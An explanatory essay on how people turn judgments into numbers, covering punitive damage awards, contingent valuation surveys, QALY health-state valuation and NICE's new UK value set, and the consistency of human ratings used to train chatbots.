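But some of the spread in dollars may not be arbitrary. People who agree that a company deserves severe punishment may disagree about how much money it takes to hurt it. Participants took company size into account when they set dollar amounts. Large companies had to pay about $1.01 million on average and medium-sized ones $526,000, even though size made no significant difference to ratings of outrage or punishment. The dollar answers therefore included a judgment that the ratings left out. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining spread came from private units and how much from different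 beliefs about what it takes to hurt a company. Participants named the dollar amounts as the hardest part of the task, which suggests that many had no firm belief to report.

### From ratings back to dollars

Sunstein and colleagues propose that jurors give only a rating and that a formula convert it into dollars. To test this, they fitted a curve for each size of company, relating punishment ratings to the community's median award. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings were closer to the community's median than the awards of juries that answered in dollars, and in the typical version the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the curves to the same medians they then tried to predict.

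The bigger problem is that the curve predicts the community's median, which is stable because it pools many people but also pools their private units. A formula based on that median would make awards consistent without giving anyone a reason to think they were right. Sunstein and colleagues recognize this and suggest that experts could set the conversion instead, using what they know about how a given sum affects a company.

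Ratings from 0 to 6 also have a weakness, because participants tended to place a case nearer the middle of the scale when they had not yet seen others to compare it with. This affected agreement much less than using dollars did.

The participants read brief descriptions, heard no lawyers and did not talk to each other. (Exxon paid for the study, as it did for the survey of birds described below.) *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people deliberated in juries of six. Discussion pushed awards up rather than bringing a jury's private units together around a sensible middle. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. One jury whose members had privately written down sums between $200,000 and $10 million agreed on $50 million.

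### Where the private unit comes from

Jurors who have no unit of their own may take one from whatever number is at hand. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates. Psychologists call this anchoring. Lawyers can supply an anchor by asking for a large sum, and Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which awards depended on the plaintiff's demand.

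Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found the same effect in what people would pay for things themselves. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down whether they would buy each at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. They knew they might have to buy something based on their answers.

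The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The ratio between their offers for the two wines was also fairly stable. Students with the highest digits offered more than three times as much for either wine as those with the lowest, but all five groups offered between about 1.35 and 1.6 times as much for the better bottle. This is close to what Clara and David did, except that here we know where the unit came from. Each group had only eleven students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

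Students may not know what a keyboard is worth and so treat any number as a clue. Ariely and colleagues therefore used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. People heard the noise, then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear more of it. In one version, 90 students first considered a payment made from the first three digits of their social security number. Those with high digits then asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low digits asked for $3.55. But the digits had no detectable effect on how annoying the students found the noise compared with missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

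In another version, students considered a payment of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid against others in their group for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Over nine rounds, the bids drew closer together within each group, but not between groups that had started from different numbers. Students who had started from 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per sound, while those who had started from a dollar earned 59 cents. High agreement between raters who all saw the same number first is therefore weak evidence that their numbers are at the right level.

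The order of the sounds also mattered. Some students priced 100 seconds of noise first and worked up to 600 seconds, while others started with 600 and worked down:

| | 100 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Started with 100 seconds | $3.78 | $7.15 |
| Started with 600 seconds | $2.01 | $5.16 |

Students' first prices were only 37% higher for six times as much noise ($5.16 against $3.78). But students who worked up from the smallest amount nearly doubled their price, and those who worked down from the largest cut theirs by more than half. Quantity affected people's first price weakly and their later changes to it much more strongly.

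### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Many contingent valuation surveys show each person a single quantity, so they collect only the first number each person gives. These surveys ask people for their willingness to pay, which is the most money they would give for an improvement that has no market price. Economists mostly use them for clean water and wildlife, but one could ask the same question about better answers from an AI.

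In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the government to use such a survey to calculate what the company owed, and it paid economists to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in two malls what their household would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that were killing migrating waterfowl. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average amount per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

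Desvousges recalled in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Economists call the result insensitivity to scope. If these answers were reward labels, a program trained on them would get little extra reward for saving 200,000 birds instead of 2,000.

The averages are less precise than they look because individual answers varied so much. The $8 difference between the average answers for the smallest and largest numbers of birds has a margin of error of about $29 either way, so the data are compatible with people paying up to about 45% more for a hundred times as many birds. The data rule out anything near a hundred times more, but nobody should expect such a large increase, since household budgets are limited and someone may reasonably care less about the hundred-thousandth duck than the first.

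Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames the questionnaire, which also described the three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. A respondent who thought in percentages would have seen three small numbers. People also filled in the forms on their own in a shopping mall, and Desvousges and colleagues discarded about 29% of the answers, including refusals to give a number and sums implausible for the person's income. Carson nonetheless counts the survey as evidence of insensitivity for anyone who accepts results from a quick mall survey.

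Schkade and Payne repeated the bird survey with 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, and they found no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson reanalysed their data without the two largest answers, and the averages became $54, $62 and $88, which rose with the number of birds. He also found a significant upward trend in the logarithms of the payments, but by his equation a hundredfold increase in birds only about doubles the payment.

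### How much more is enough

Carson argues more broadly that surveys can produce insensitive answers but that careful ones usually needn't. He lists over 30 tests that asked separate groups about different quantities, whereas the economists Diamond and Hausman said in 1994 that they knew of hardly any. He also points out that people distinguish sharply between goods. In one study, arthritis patients would have paid $5,000 on average for a treatment, and in another, Florida fishermen would have paid 65 cents for a plan to let them catch more of one kind of fish.

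The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Economic theory, as Carson notes, only requires that people pay no less for more of something they want. Without further assumptions, it does not determine how much more they should pay. In a survey about wilderness, for example, people offered $29 on average to protect one area and $79 to protect all 57. The first area made up about a tenth of the total acreage. Carson rightly counts this as a clear rejection of insensitivity to the amount protected. But passing the test only shows that the answers are in the right order. A court setting damages, like a designer setting rewards, also needs to know how much more one outcome is worth than another.

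A panel convened by the American government made sensitivity to scope a requirement in 1993, partly because of the bird survey. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues were still arguing with Desvousges and others about how to apply the panel's standard. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing oil spills of four sizes and got an ambiguous result from their basic analysis. The OECD says contingent valuation is still controversial after thousands of studies, and quotes Hausman's 2012 verdict that it is "hopeless".

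Many researchers have meanwhile switched to choice experiments, in which respondents see several levels of damage or protection, each at a price, and pick one. Boyle, who worked on the bird survey, wrote in the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues' report that the survey had asked more of people than shopping does, because shoppers can see the alternatives side by side. Answers in choice experiments tend to vary more with quantity, as the results from students who priced both long and short noises would suggest. It is less clear that the amounts are accurate. In 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, the hypothetical payments were typically 35% higher, and Boyle cites evidence that choice experiments may overstate by more.

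## Putting numbers on states of health

Health economists have spent decades asking the public for the kind of number that jurors find hard to give, and governments act on the answers. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which medicines to pay for. It may have to compare a cancer drug that adds a few months of life with an eczema treatment that adds none, so it converts both benefits into quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a worse state usually counts as a fraction of one. The fractions come from interviews with the public.

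Interviewers first need a standard way to describe a state of health. Many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about five things: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three answers to each question, which makes 243 states, and the newer one has five, which makes 3,125. The code 11122 means no problems with the first three things and some problems with the last two. A formula called a value set gives every state a number.

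### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is the visual scale, which looks like a thermometer marked from 0 to 100. People mark where each state belongs. In *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*, Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997) had students place 13 states on such a scale and told them to make the gaps between the marks match how much they preferred one state to another. Dividing a mark by 100 gives the state's value.

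In the time trade-off, people choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. In *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex*, people imagined that they had 57 years left with a skin condition. The interviewer asked whether they would give up 1 year to be rid of it, then 56, and kept alternating between low and high numbers until they had no preference. The value of the state is the number of healthy years divided by the number of years in the state.

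The standard gamble replaces lost years with a risk of death. People choose between staying in the state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The value of the state is the p at which they are indifferent. This procedure follows the utility theorem, with death as the worst outcome and full health as the best.

### Death as zero

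The theorem does not fix the zero or the unit of a person's utilities, so health economists give everyone the same two reference points, 0 for being dead and 1 for full health. Two people who both answer 0.70 are therefore making the same claim, that the state lies 70% of the way from death to full health. Essay ratings have neither reference point, and punitive damages in dollars have only the zero.

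The fixed points still don't establish that a healthy year is worth as much to one person as to another, and no interview could. Counting everyone's healthy year as 1 is a defensible decision to treat people equally.

Death has to be the zero because QALYs add up over time, and a year in which someone is dead should add nothing to the total. Any other zero would reward or penalise survival. Krabbe and colleagues replaced death with the "worst imaginable health state" in the visual scale, the trade-off and the gamble. This made the three methods easier to compare, but researchers would have to rescale the values before multiplying them by years.

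Some people think certain states are worse than being dead. In the usual time trade-off they would refuse even one year of the state, so the interviewer switches to a second question. The person imagines ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state, and says how many years of full health alone would be just as good. If the answer is six, the person would give up four healthy years to avoid ten years in the state, and the state's value is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4. Researchers call the two questions together the composite time trade-off.

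The lowest possible score in this version is −1, because there are only ten healthy years to give up. The gamble has no lower limit. For a state worse than death, the person chooses between certain death and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and the bad state otherwise. If the person is indifferent at p, the state's value is −p/(1 − p), which is −1 at 50% and −9 at 90%. So values below zero depend heavily on the form of the question, even though zero and the top of the scale are fixed.

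People also give inconsistent answers about whether a state is better or worse than death, which is set at zero. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, 23% of respondents rated the worst state in the three-level EQ-5D as better than death using time trade-off for an adult, and 37% did so on a visual scale. Across three methods, 47% contradicted themselves at least once.

### Two prices for one treatment

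Suppose someone is indifferent between ten years with frequent headaches and seven years in full health. Their time trade-off value for living with the headaches is 0.70. The same person would accept a treatment that would either cure or kill them only if the chance of a cure were at least 85%, so their standard gamble value is 0.85. A new drug costs £60,000 more than current care and would give them ten years free of headaches.

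Using the first value, the drug adds 0.30 QALYs a year, or 3 in total, at a cost of £20,000 per QALY. Using the second, it adds 0.15 a year, or 1.5 in total, at £40,000 per QALY. In April 2026, NICE raised its threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. The same drug for the same patient is therefore comfortably below the range with the first value and above it with the second.

The two values differ by only 0.15, but the benefit of a cure is 1 minus the value of the state, so the higher value gives half the benefit. Small disagreements about mild conditions can therefore greatly change the cost per QALY.

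### The same people, different numbers

The gap in this example is somewhat larger than the average gap in experiments. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, used both methods with 97 students in Rotterdam, who imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. For three states of increasing severity, the average values were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.39 by the trade-off and 0.75, 0.71 and 0.52 by the gamble. If a £60,000 treatment replaced ten years in the mildest state with ten years of full health, it would cost about £18,000 per QALY by the trade-off values and £24,000 by the gamble values.

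Krabbe and colleagues compared more methods. Their 104 students also said how much of their monthly budget they would give up permanently to be healthy again. The researchers put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

| State | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Visual scale | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some problems with usual activities only | 96 | 93 | 73 | 87 |
| Some pain and some anxiety | 89 | 86 | 55 | 81 |
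| Severe pain and anxiety, some problems with everything else | 52 | 45 | 22 | 52 |
| Some anxiety, severe problems with everything else | 34 | 28 | 11 | 46 |

All four methods ranked the 13 states in nearly the same order, but the distances between the states differed. A year with some pain and anxiety loses about a tenth of its value when measured by the gamble and almost half when measured by the visual scale. Krabbe and colleagues found that a simple curve would convert the average visual scale ratings into numbers close to the other two sets. They took this as support for using the visual scale with that correction, because the scale is easier.

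The relationship between the methods varies, though. In *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, the mildest state averaged 0.78 on the visual scale and 0.80 in a trade-off over ten years, so there was little to correct. When people traded years from their whole life expectancy instead, the average fell to 0.70, which means that changing the length of time in the question had a larger effect than changing the method.

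### Asked again three weeks later

The same person's answers can also change over time. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, interviewers in Lebanon repeated the standard gamble with 21 people after three to four weeks. The intraclass correlation was 0.67. This measure is 1 if everyone repeats their first answers exactly, and it falls as the changes grow relative to the differences between answers. Six of the 21 changed their minds about which state was the worst.

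Most of the figures for the visual scale come from people rating their own health. *Reliability of the quality of life-aged care consumers (QOL-ACC) and EQ-5D-5L* found a correlation of 0.70 between repeated ratings by 78 older people receiving care at home. *Quality of life of the Indonesian general population* found a correlation of only 0.45 among 206 people who answered twice, about 17 days apart, even though at least 90% of their answers to each of the five EQ-5D questions stayed the same.

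The thermometer alone doesn't explain the Indonesian result. When the researchers converted the five answers into a single value, which involves no judgment, the correlation was even lower, at 0.37. Most of the general population is fairly healthy, and when people differ so little, small changes can lower the correlation. A person's health can also change in 17 days. These studies therefore don't establish how reliably people would rate a fixed description of somebody else's illness. When Krabbe and colleagues compared their five methods on fixed descriptions, the visual scale was the most reliable. Its ratings were also the furthest from what the same students chose when they had to give up years of life or take a risk.

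People can also make errors within one sitting. Of the 97 students in Rotterdam, 29 gave at least one state a lower value than another that was worse in some respects and better in none. Two further students refused to give up any time, which would have made every illness as good as full health, so the researchers had to exclude them.

### Why the gamble gives higher values

The traditional explanation for the gap between the methods is that most people care more about the next few years than about later ones. A trade-off value of 0.70 is correct only if seven years are worth exactly 70% of ten, and for these people the first seven are worth more. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, the first seven make up 75% of the value of ten, and the true value of the headaches is 0.75. On this account, the trade-off value is too low, and the gamble gives the right one because both of its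 options involve the same length of life.

Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities...*, argued that the standard gamble has errors of its own, because people don't treat risk as the utility theorem requires. One error is probability weighting, the tendency to overweight probabilities below roughly 35% and underweight those above it. In Bleichrodt's illustration, a person treats a 70% chance as if it were 55%, so they answer 70% in the gamble for a state that is worth only 0.55 to them. Answers in standard gambles are usually well above 35%, so the error mostly pushes values up.

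Another is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Someone who imagines being in the state sees full health as a gain and death as a loss. Suppose the state is really worth 0.74 to them. Recovery would gain them 0.26 and death would lose them 0.74, so without loss aversion they would accept a 74% chance of success. If losses count double, they are indifferent when

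p × 0.26 = 2 × (1 − p) × 0.74

and p comes out at about 85%. That person would look exactly like the headache patient above.

Loss aversion can't explain the gap between the methods by itself, because it also raises values in the trade-off, where the loss is the years given up. In the formulas that Lipman and colleagues use, a state worth 0.74 would get 0.85 from both methods if loss aversion were the only error. The gap has to come from probability weighting, which affects only the gamble, and time preference, which affects only the trade-off.

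Bleichrodt adds that people pay more attention to the quantity they answer in. In the trade-off they answer in years, so they become reluctant to give up years, which raises the value again. In the gamble the effect could raise or lower the value. He concludes that the errors in the gamble mostly add up, while those in the trade-off pull in opposite directions and may roughly cancel. This would explain a result in *Standard gamble, time trade-off and rating scale* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 1997). Trade-off values predicted people's direct rankings of different lives better than gamble values or ratings did. If time preference were the only problem, the gamble should have done at least as well.

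Lipman and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and attitude to time, then removing the effects of all three from the values. For the mildest state, the trade-off value fell from 0.67 to 0.49 and the gamble value from 0.75 to 0.51. The remaining differences between methods were not statistically significant for any of the three states. So the errors Bleichrodt named can account for the gap, at least in these students.

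His suggestion that the trade-off's errors cancel had less support, since the correction lowered the trade-off values by about a quarter. Adjusting for time alone also lowered them, although under the traditional explanation it should raise them. When the researchers fitted standard curves to each student's attitudes instead of using the raw measurements, the gamble values stayed about 0.1 higher than the trade-off values.

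The corrected numbers are also strange. The mildest state involved only slight problems with walking and usual activities. Its official Dutch value is 0.876, but the corrected value of 0.49 implies that people would give up about half their remaining life to be rid of these problems. Lipman and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on such figures, which seems right.

### New values for the United Kingdom

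NICE uses values based on choices rather than ratings, and the UK's value sets use the time trade-off. The old UK set is based on interviews from the early 1990s. Researchers published a replacement for England in 2018, but NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that NICE refused to use it and asked for a new study because independent reviewers had raised concerns about the data and the modelling.

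In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) report interviewing 1,200 adults, 1,102 by video and the rest in person, using the composite time trade-off. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary by the health economics society ISPOR, the interviews ran from January to September 2023 and each person valued ten states. Participants could review their answers and flag any they would reconsider, which the researchers then excluded. Outside experts checked the data at five points during the study.

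The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 states. A statistical model filled in the rest by estimating how much each level of each problem lowers a state's value. This is possible only because five short answers describe every state completely.

The worst possible state is now worth −0.567, compared with −0.594 before, so the two ends of the scale have hardly moved. But Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, calculate that the average across all states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. One reason is that the old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem, and 211 of the 243 states had one. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less.

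This may partly reflect a change in what the British care about, but *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, warns that the questionnaire and the interview method changed as well. The rejected set for England put the worst state at −0.285, about half as far below death as the sets before and after it. The public is unlikely to have changed its mind twice, so the changes in method probably explain some of the difference.

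If a health state is valued at 0.85 instead of 0.70, curing it gains fewer QALYs, but keeping someone alive in it gains more. Biz and colleagues reran 39 past NICE decisions with the new, higher values. The cost per QALY fell by an average of 11% for the 17 decisions on cancer drugs, but rose by 61% for 11 decisions on drugs that improve life without lengthening it, such as those for migraine and psoriasis. A 61% rise would take a drug from £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of NICE's range, to about £40,000, above the top. The percentages are estimates, because the researchers had to predict how patients who filled in the old questionnaire would have answered the new one.

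NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. In its April proposal, NICE had said that it would not reopen old decisions just because the values had changed. Two similar drugs may therefore get different verdicts depending on when NICE assessed them.

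### Averages and individuals

Defenders of these methods can accept most of the complaints about individual answers, because NICE decides for large groups of patients and needs only the average. Averages can be stable even when individual answers are not. In the Lebanese study, six of 21 people changed their minds about the worst state, but the average value moved by less than 0.01 between the two interviews. Dolan, Gudex and colleagues describe the answers of 3,395 people in the earlier British survey as highly consistent in *The time trade-off method*.

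The arithmetic supports this defence. In the new UK study, 1,200 people each valued ten states, giving about 12,000 answers in total, or nearly 120 for each of the 102 states. If answers vary as much as the Rotterdam students' did, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, the average for one state has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. The model reduces this margin further by using the answers for all the states together. The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 either way for one person's answer.

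But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most people discount large probabilities, a standard gamble survey of a million people will produce a very precise number that is too high. Dolan, Gudex and the same colleagues had concluded in *Valuing health states* (1996) that both the gamble and the trade-off assume too much about people's preferences to be perfect proxies for utility.

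Even if NICE measures every treatment with the same method, a shared bias can still do harm because it doesn't multiply all benefits by the same amount, as the effect of the new values on cancer and migraine drugs shows. A consistent method does at least stop companies from choosing whichever one favours their product, and NICE may not be able to ask for much more, since no true values exist to check against.

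The average may also not suit the decisions NICE has to make, because interviewers ask people to imagine their own lives, whereas NICE has to share out a budget among strangers. OHE points to studies in which people were asked how the health service should treat patients near the end of life, and often preferred improving those patients' remaining time to extending it. The new value set instead shifts NICE's calculations towards extending life.

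The first obstacle to labeling AI outputs this way is the amount of work. The UK researchers needed about 12,000 carefully supervised answers to value 102 descriptions, and could then apply the results to every patient who fills in the questionnaire. A chatbot's replies don't reduce to five multiple-choice answers, so their ratings can't be reused in the same way. A developer who collects one or two ratings for each reply has to rely on individual judgments, which health economists average across many people.

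## The same chatbot reply rated twice

A developer who relies on one or two ratings per reply needs to know whether the same people would give the same numbers again. Few developers know this, because in most collections of AI ratings, people rarely judge the same reply twice.

In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that the ratings used to train chatbots may not reflect real preferences. They looked for repeated ratings in two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people rated chatbots with no guidelines on what makes a reply good (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people scored various requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

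### Pairs that ought to match

The researchers used a program that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar requests that the same person had handled. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). One person in PRISM gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help.

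People have long given survey researchers answers like these. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost random answers. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues put non-attitudes at one end of a range that runs to real preferences at the other. They then sorted 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs, in which a person had rated exactly the same reply twice, into four categories:

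| Category | Explanation | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but has to enter a number | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
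| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but is still undecided | A chatbot agreeing with a statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

A clearer form might prevent misreadings, but it can't elicit an opinion the rater doesn't have, so Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight.

### What the 44 repeats can show

The researchers chose these 44 pairs because the scores disagreed. They don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we can't use the pairs to estimate how reliable PRISM's ratings are. The 57% they classify as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent repeats, not of all ratings. The greeting probably accounts for three of the 44 pairs, since its three scores can be paired in three ways.

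The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. One question they asked when classifying a pair was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They took it as support for the categories that all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar messages were non-attitudes, but this result was close to guaranteed because they had already decided that nobody could have much of a preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a missing opinion can look the same as a very unstable one.

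Another possible explanation is that this person had a stable view of the greeting but no stable way of turning it into a number. Someone might give it 100 because nothing is wrong with it, 50 because nothing is special about it, or 10 because it contains no information. All three scores are reasonable, and PRISM had no guidelines for choosing between them. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which may be how some raters decline to judge.

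An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives more direct evidence that raters can lack firm preferences. Fifty people picked the better of two AI replies, and in some trials the researchers then showed them the rejected reply as their choice. Some participants accepted the swap and gave reasons that fitted the reply they had rejected. Others did not report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have had some preference.

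### Twenty per cent or fifty-six

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The appendix gives an earlier figure of about 27% for the share of PRISM raters with at least one inconsistent pair. If that is right, the median rater's rate among the 683 pairs was zero. A median can be higher than the overall rate if a few very consistent people contribute most of the pairs, but that doesn't seem to explain the 56%.

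The appendix also describes a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, and the 56% almost certainly comes from that pool. The average gap of 23.7 points, which the paper reports alongside the 683 pairs, probably does too. If 80% of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average to produce a gap of 23.7, but the 44 exact repeats differed by only 35.

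The wider pool is a poor measure of inconsistency because two similar requests can receive very different replies. Someone who rates a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is rating properly. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical requests but only 65 had identical replies. In the wider pool, the rate stayed at 54% to 55% at every threshold for how similar the requests had to be, which makes sense if most of the rating gaps came from differences between the replies.

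In PluriHarms the overall rate and the median rater's rate nearly match (36% and 37%), but this dataset has a similar problem. All its pairs come from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers considered only three of these equivalent. In the other four, one request was worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty to a cat, and the researchers expected different scores. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases were gaps of more than 15 points in the direction the researchers thought correct.

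The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps that large occurred 5% of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% of the time for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average score was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, so the wording affected the group and not only a few careless people.

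### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent ratings change safety decisions. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that dropping the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined verdicts more permissive, rather than only adding random noise.

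This inconsistency score measures how much a person's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of their scores. It doesn't use repeated items. Someone who separates mild cases from serious ones will therefore look less consistent than someone who gives every request on the theme 100. That could explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

In the appendix, 17 verdicts also flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Since keeping either half changes some verdicts, part of the effect may come from having different people on the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model, and nobody has shown that it does.

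### Repeats that researchers planned

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got steadier answers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where they deliberately hid repeats among the items. Eight people rated how similar pairs of AI replies were, from 1 to 5. Each person saw three of the pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the replies in reverse order. The ratings changed by an average of 0.33 points for overall similarity, 0.25 for form and 0.21 for meaning, and never by more than one point. People rated similarity rather than quality, and they may have remembered some of their first answers.

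The contrast with PRISM is also smaller than it looks. One point on a five-point scale is a quarter of the whole range, so a one-point change would fail Ghafouri and colleagues' 15-point test. Of the 24 repeats, 8 (33%) moved by a point for overall similarity and 5 (21%) did for meaning, which is no better than the 20% that were inconsistent in PRISM. On a coarse scale, a tiny change of mind can move a rating into the next category. Qiu and colleagues found no one who moved from one end of the scale to the other.

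In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) asked five experts to judge answers from an AI assistant that helps chemists design drugs. The experts chose one of three labels on each of four criteria, and 5 of the 35 answers were hidden duplicates. On the duplicates, they gave the same label 82% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

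Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items as a check would add only $250 to a $5,000 job. To judge individual raters, they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, far more than the three or five in these studies.

People sometimes change a rating because they have learned more. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their own conversations with AI straight away, and again when their browsing or email suggested they had acted on the advice, for instance by booking a trip. Across 71 conversations, most changes in trust ratings were downward, and people said this was because they had checked the advice or looked at their options again. If a developer treated those changes as noise and averaged the two ratings, the result would be less informed than the later rating alone.

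### Questions that raters answer alike

How reliable a rating is depends a great deal on the question. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who gradually becomes convinced that algorithms control almost everyone. Four trained psychology students judged all 449 replies. Their agreement, again with 1 as perfect and 0 as chance, ranged from 0.76 to 0.17:

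| What the students judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| How far the chatbot recognised a mental health problem | 0.76 |
| How often it gave facts about technology | 0.62 |
| How often it recommended something to do | 0.57 |
| How often it interpreted the user's psychology | 0.49 |
| How certain it sounded | 0.36 |
| How often it offered emotional support | 0.35 |
| How often it explained psychology in general | 0.27 |
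| Whether it told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help | 0.17 |

The students agreed least on the last question even though it was the only one with a yes-or-no answer, so having fewer options doesn't make a question easy. It combined two conditions, and the students disagreed about whether recommending a therapist was enough. One student answered yes for 6% of replies and another for 38%.

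Sterna and colleagues split the question into whether the chatbot recommended professional help at all and whether it explicitly told the user to use chatbots less or stop. In a sample of 43 replies, two coders agreed on 84% for the first question and 95% for the second, or 0.68 and 0.90 after correcting for chance. The coders weren't the four students, so the change of people may explain some of the improvement. Still, the replies were the same, and the original wording was probably the main problem.

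The drug discovery experts show a similar pattern. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer was complete (0.63), and they had notes on what each answer should include. Agreement was only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity and whether the assistant had kept to its proper role. One expert judged that 1 of 30 answers did less than the role required, while another judged that 13 did. Agreement also varied in *Rating the Raters* (2026), where people judged the same set of comments rather than chatbot replies, and agreed at 0.81 about respect but 0.54 about status.

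In these studies, people agreed best when they could check the text against a list or a description of each possible answer. When they had to supply their own standard, each person could rate consistently and still disagree with the others, so asking the same person twice would not reveal the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues' raters were most stable when they judged similarity of meaning, but they also agreed least with each other on it (0.33). Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

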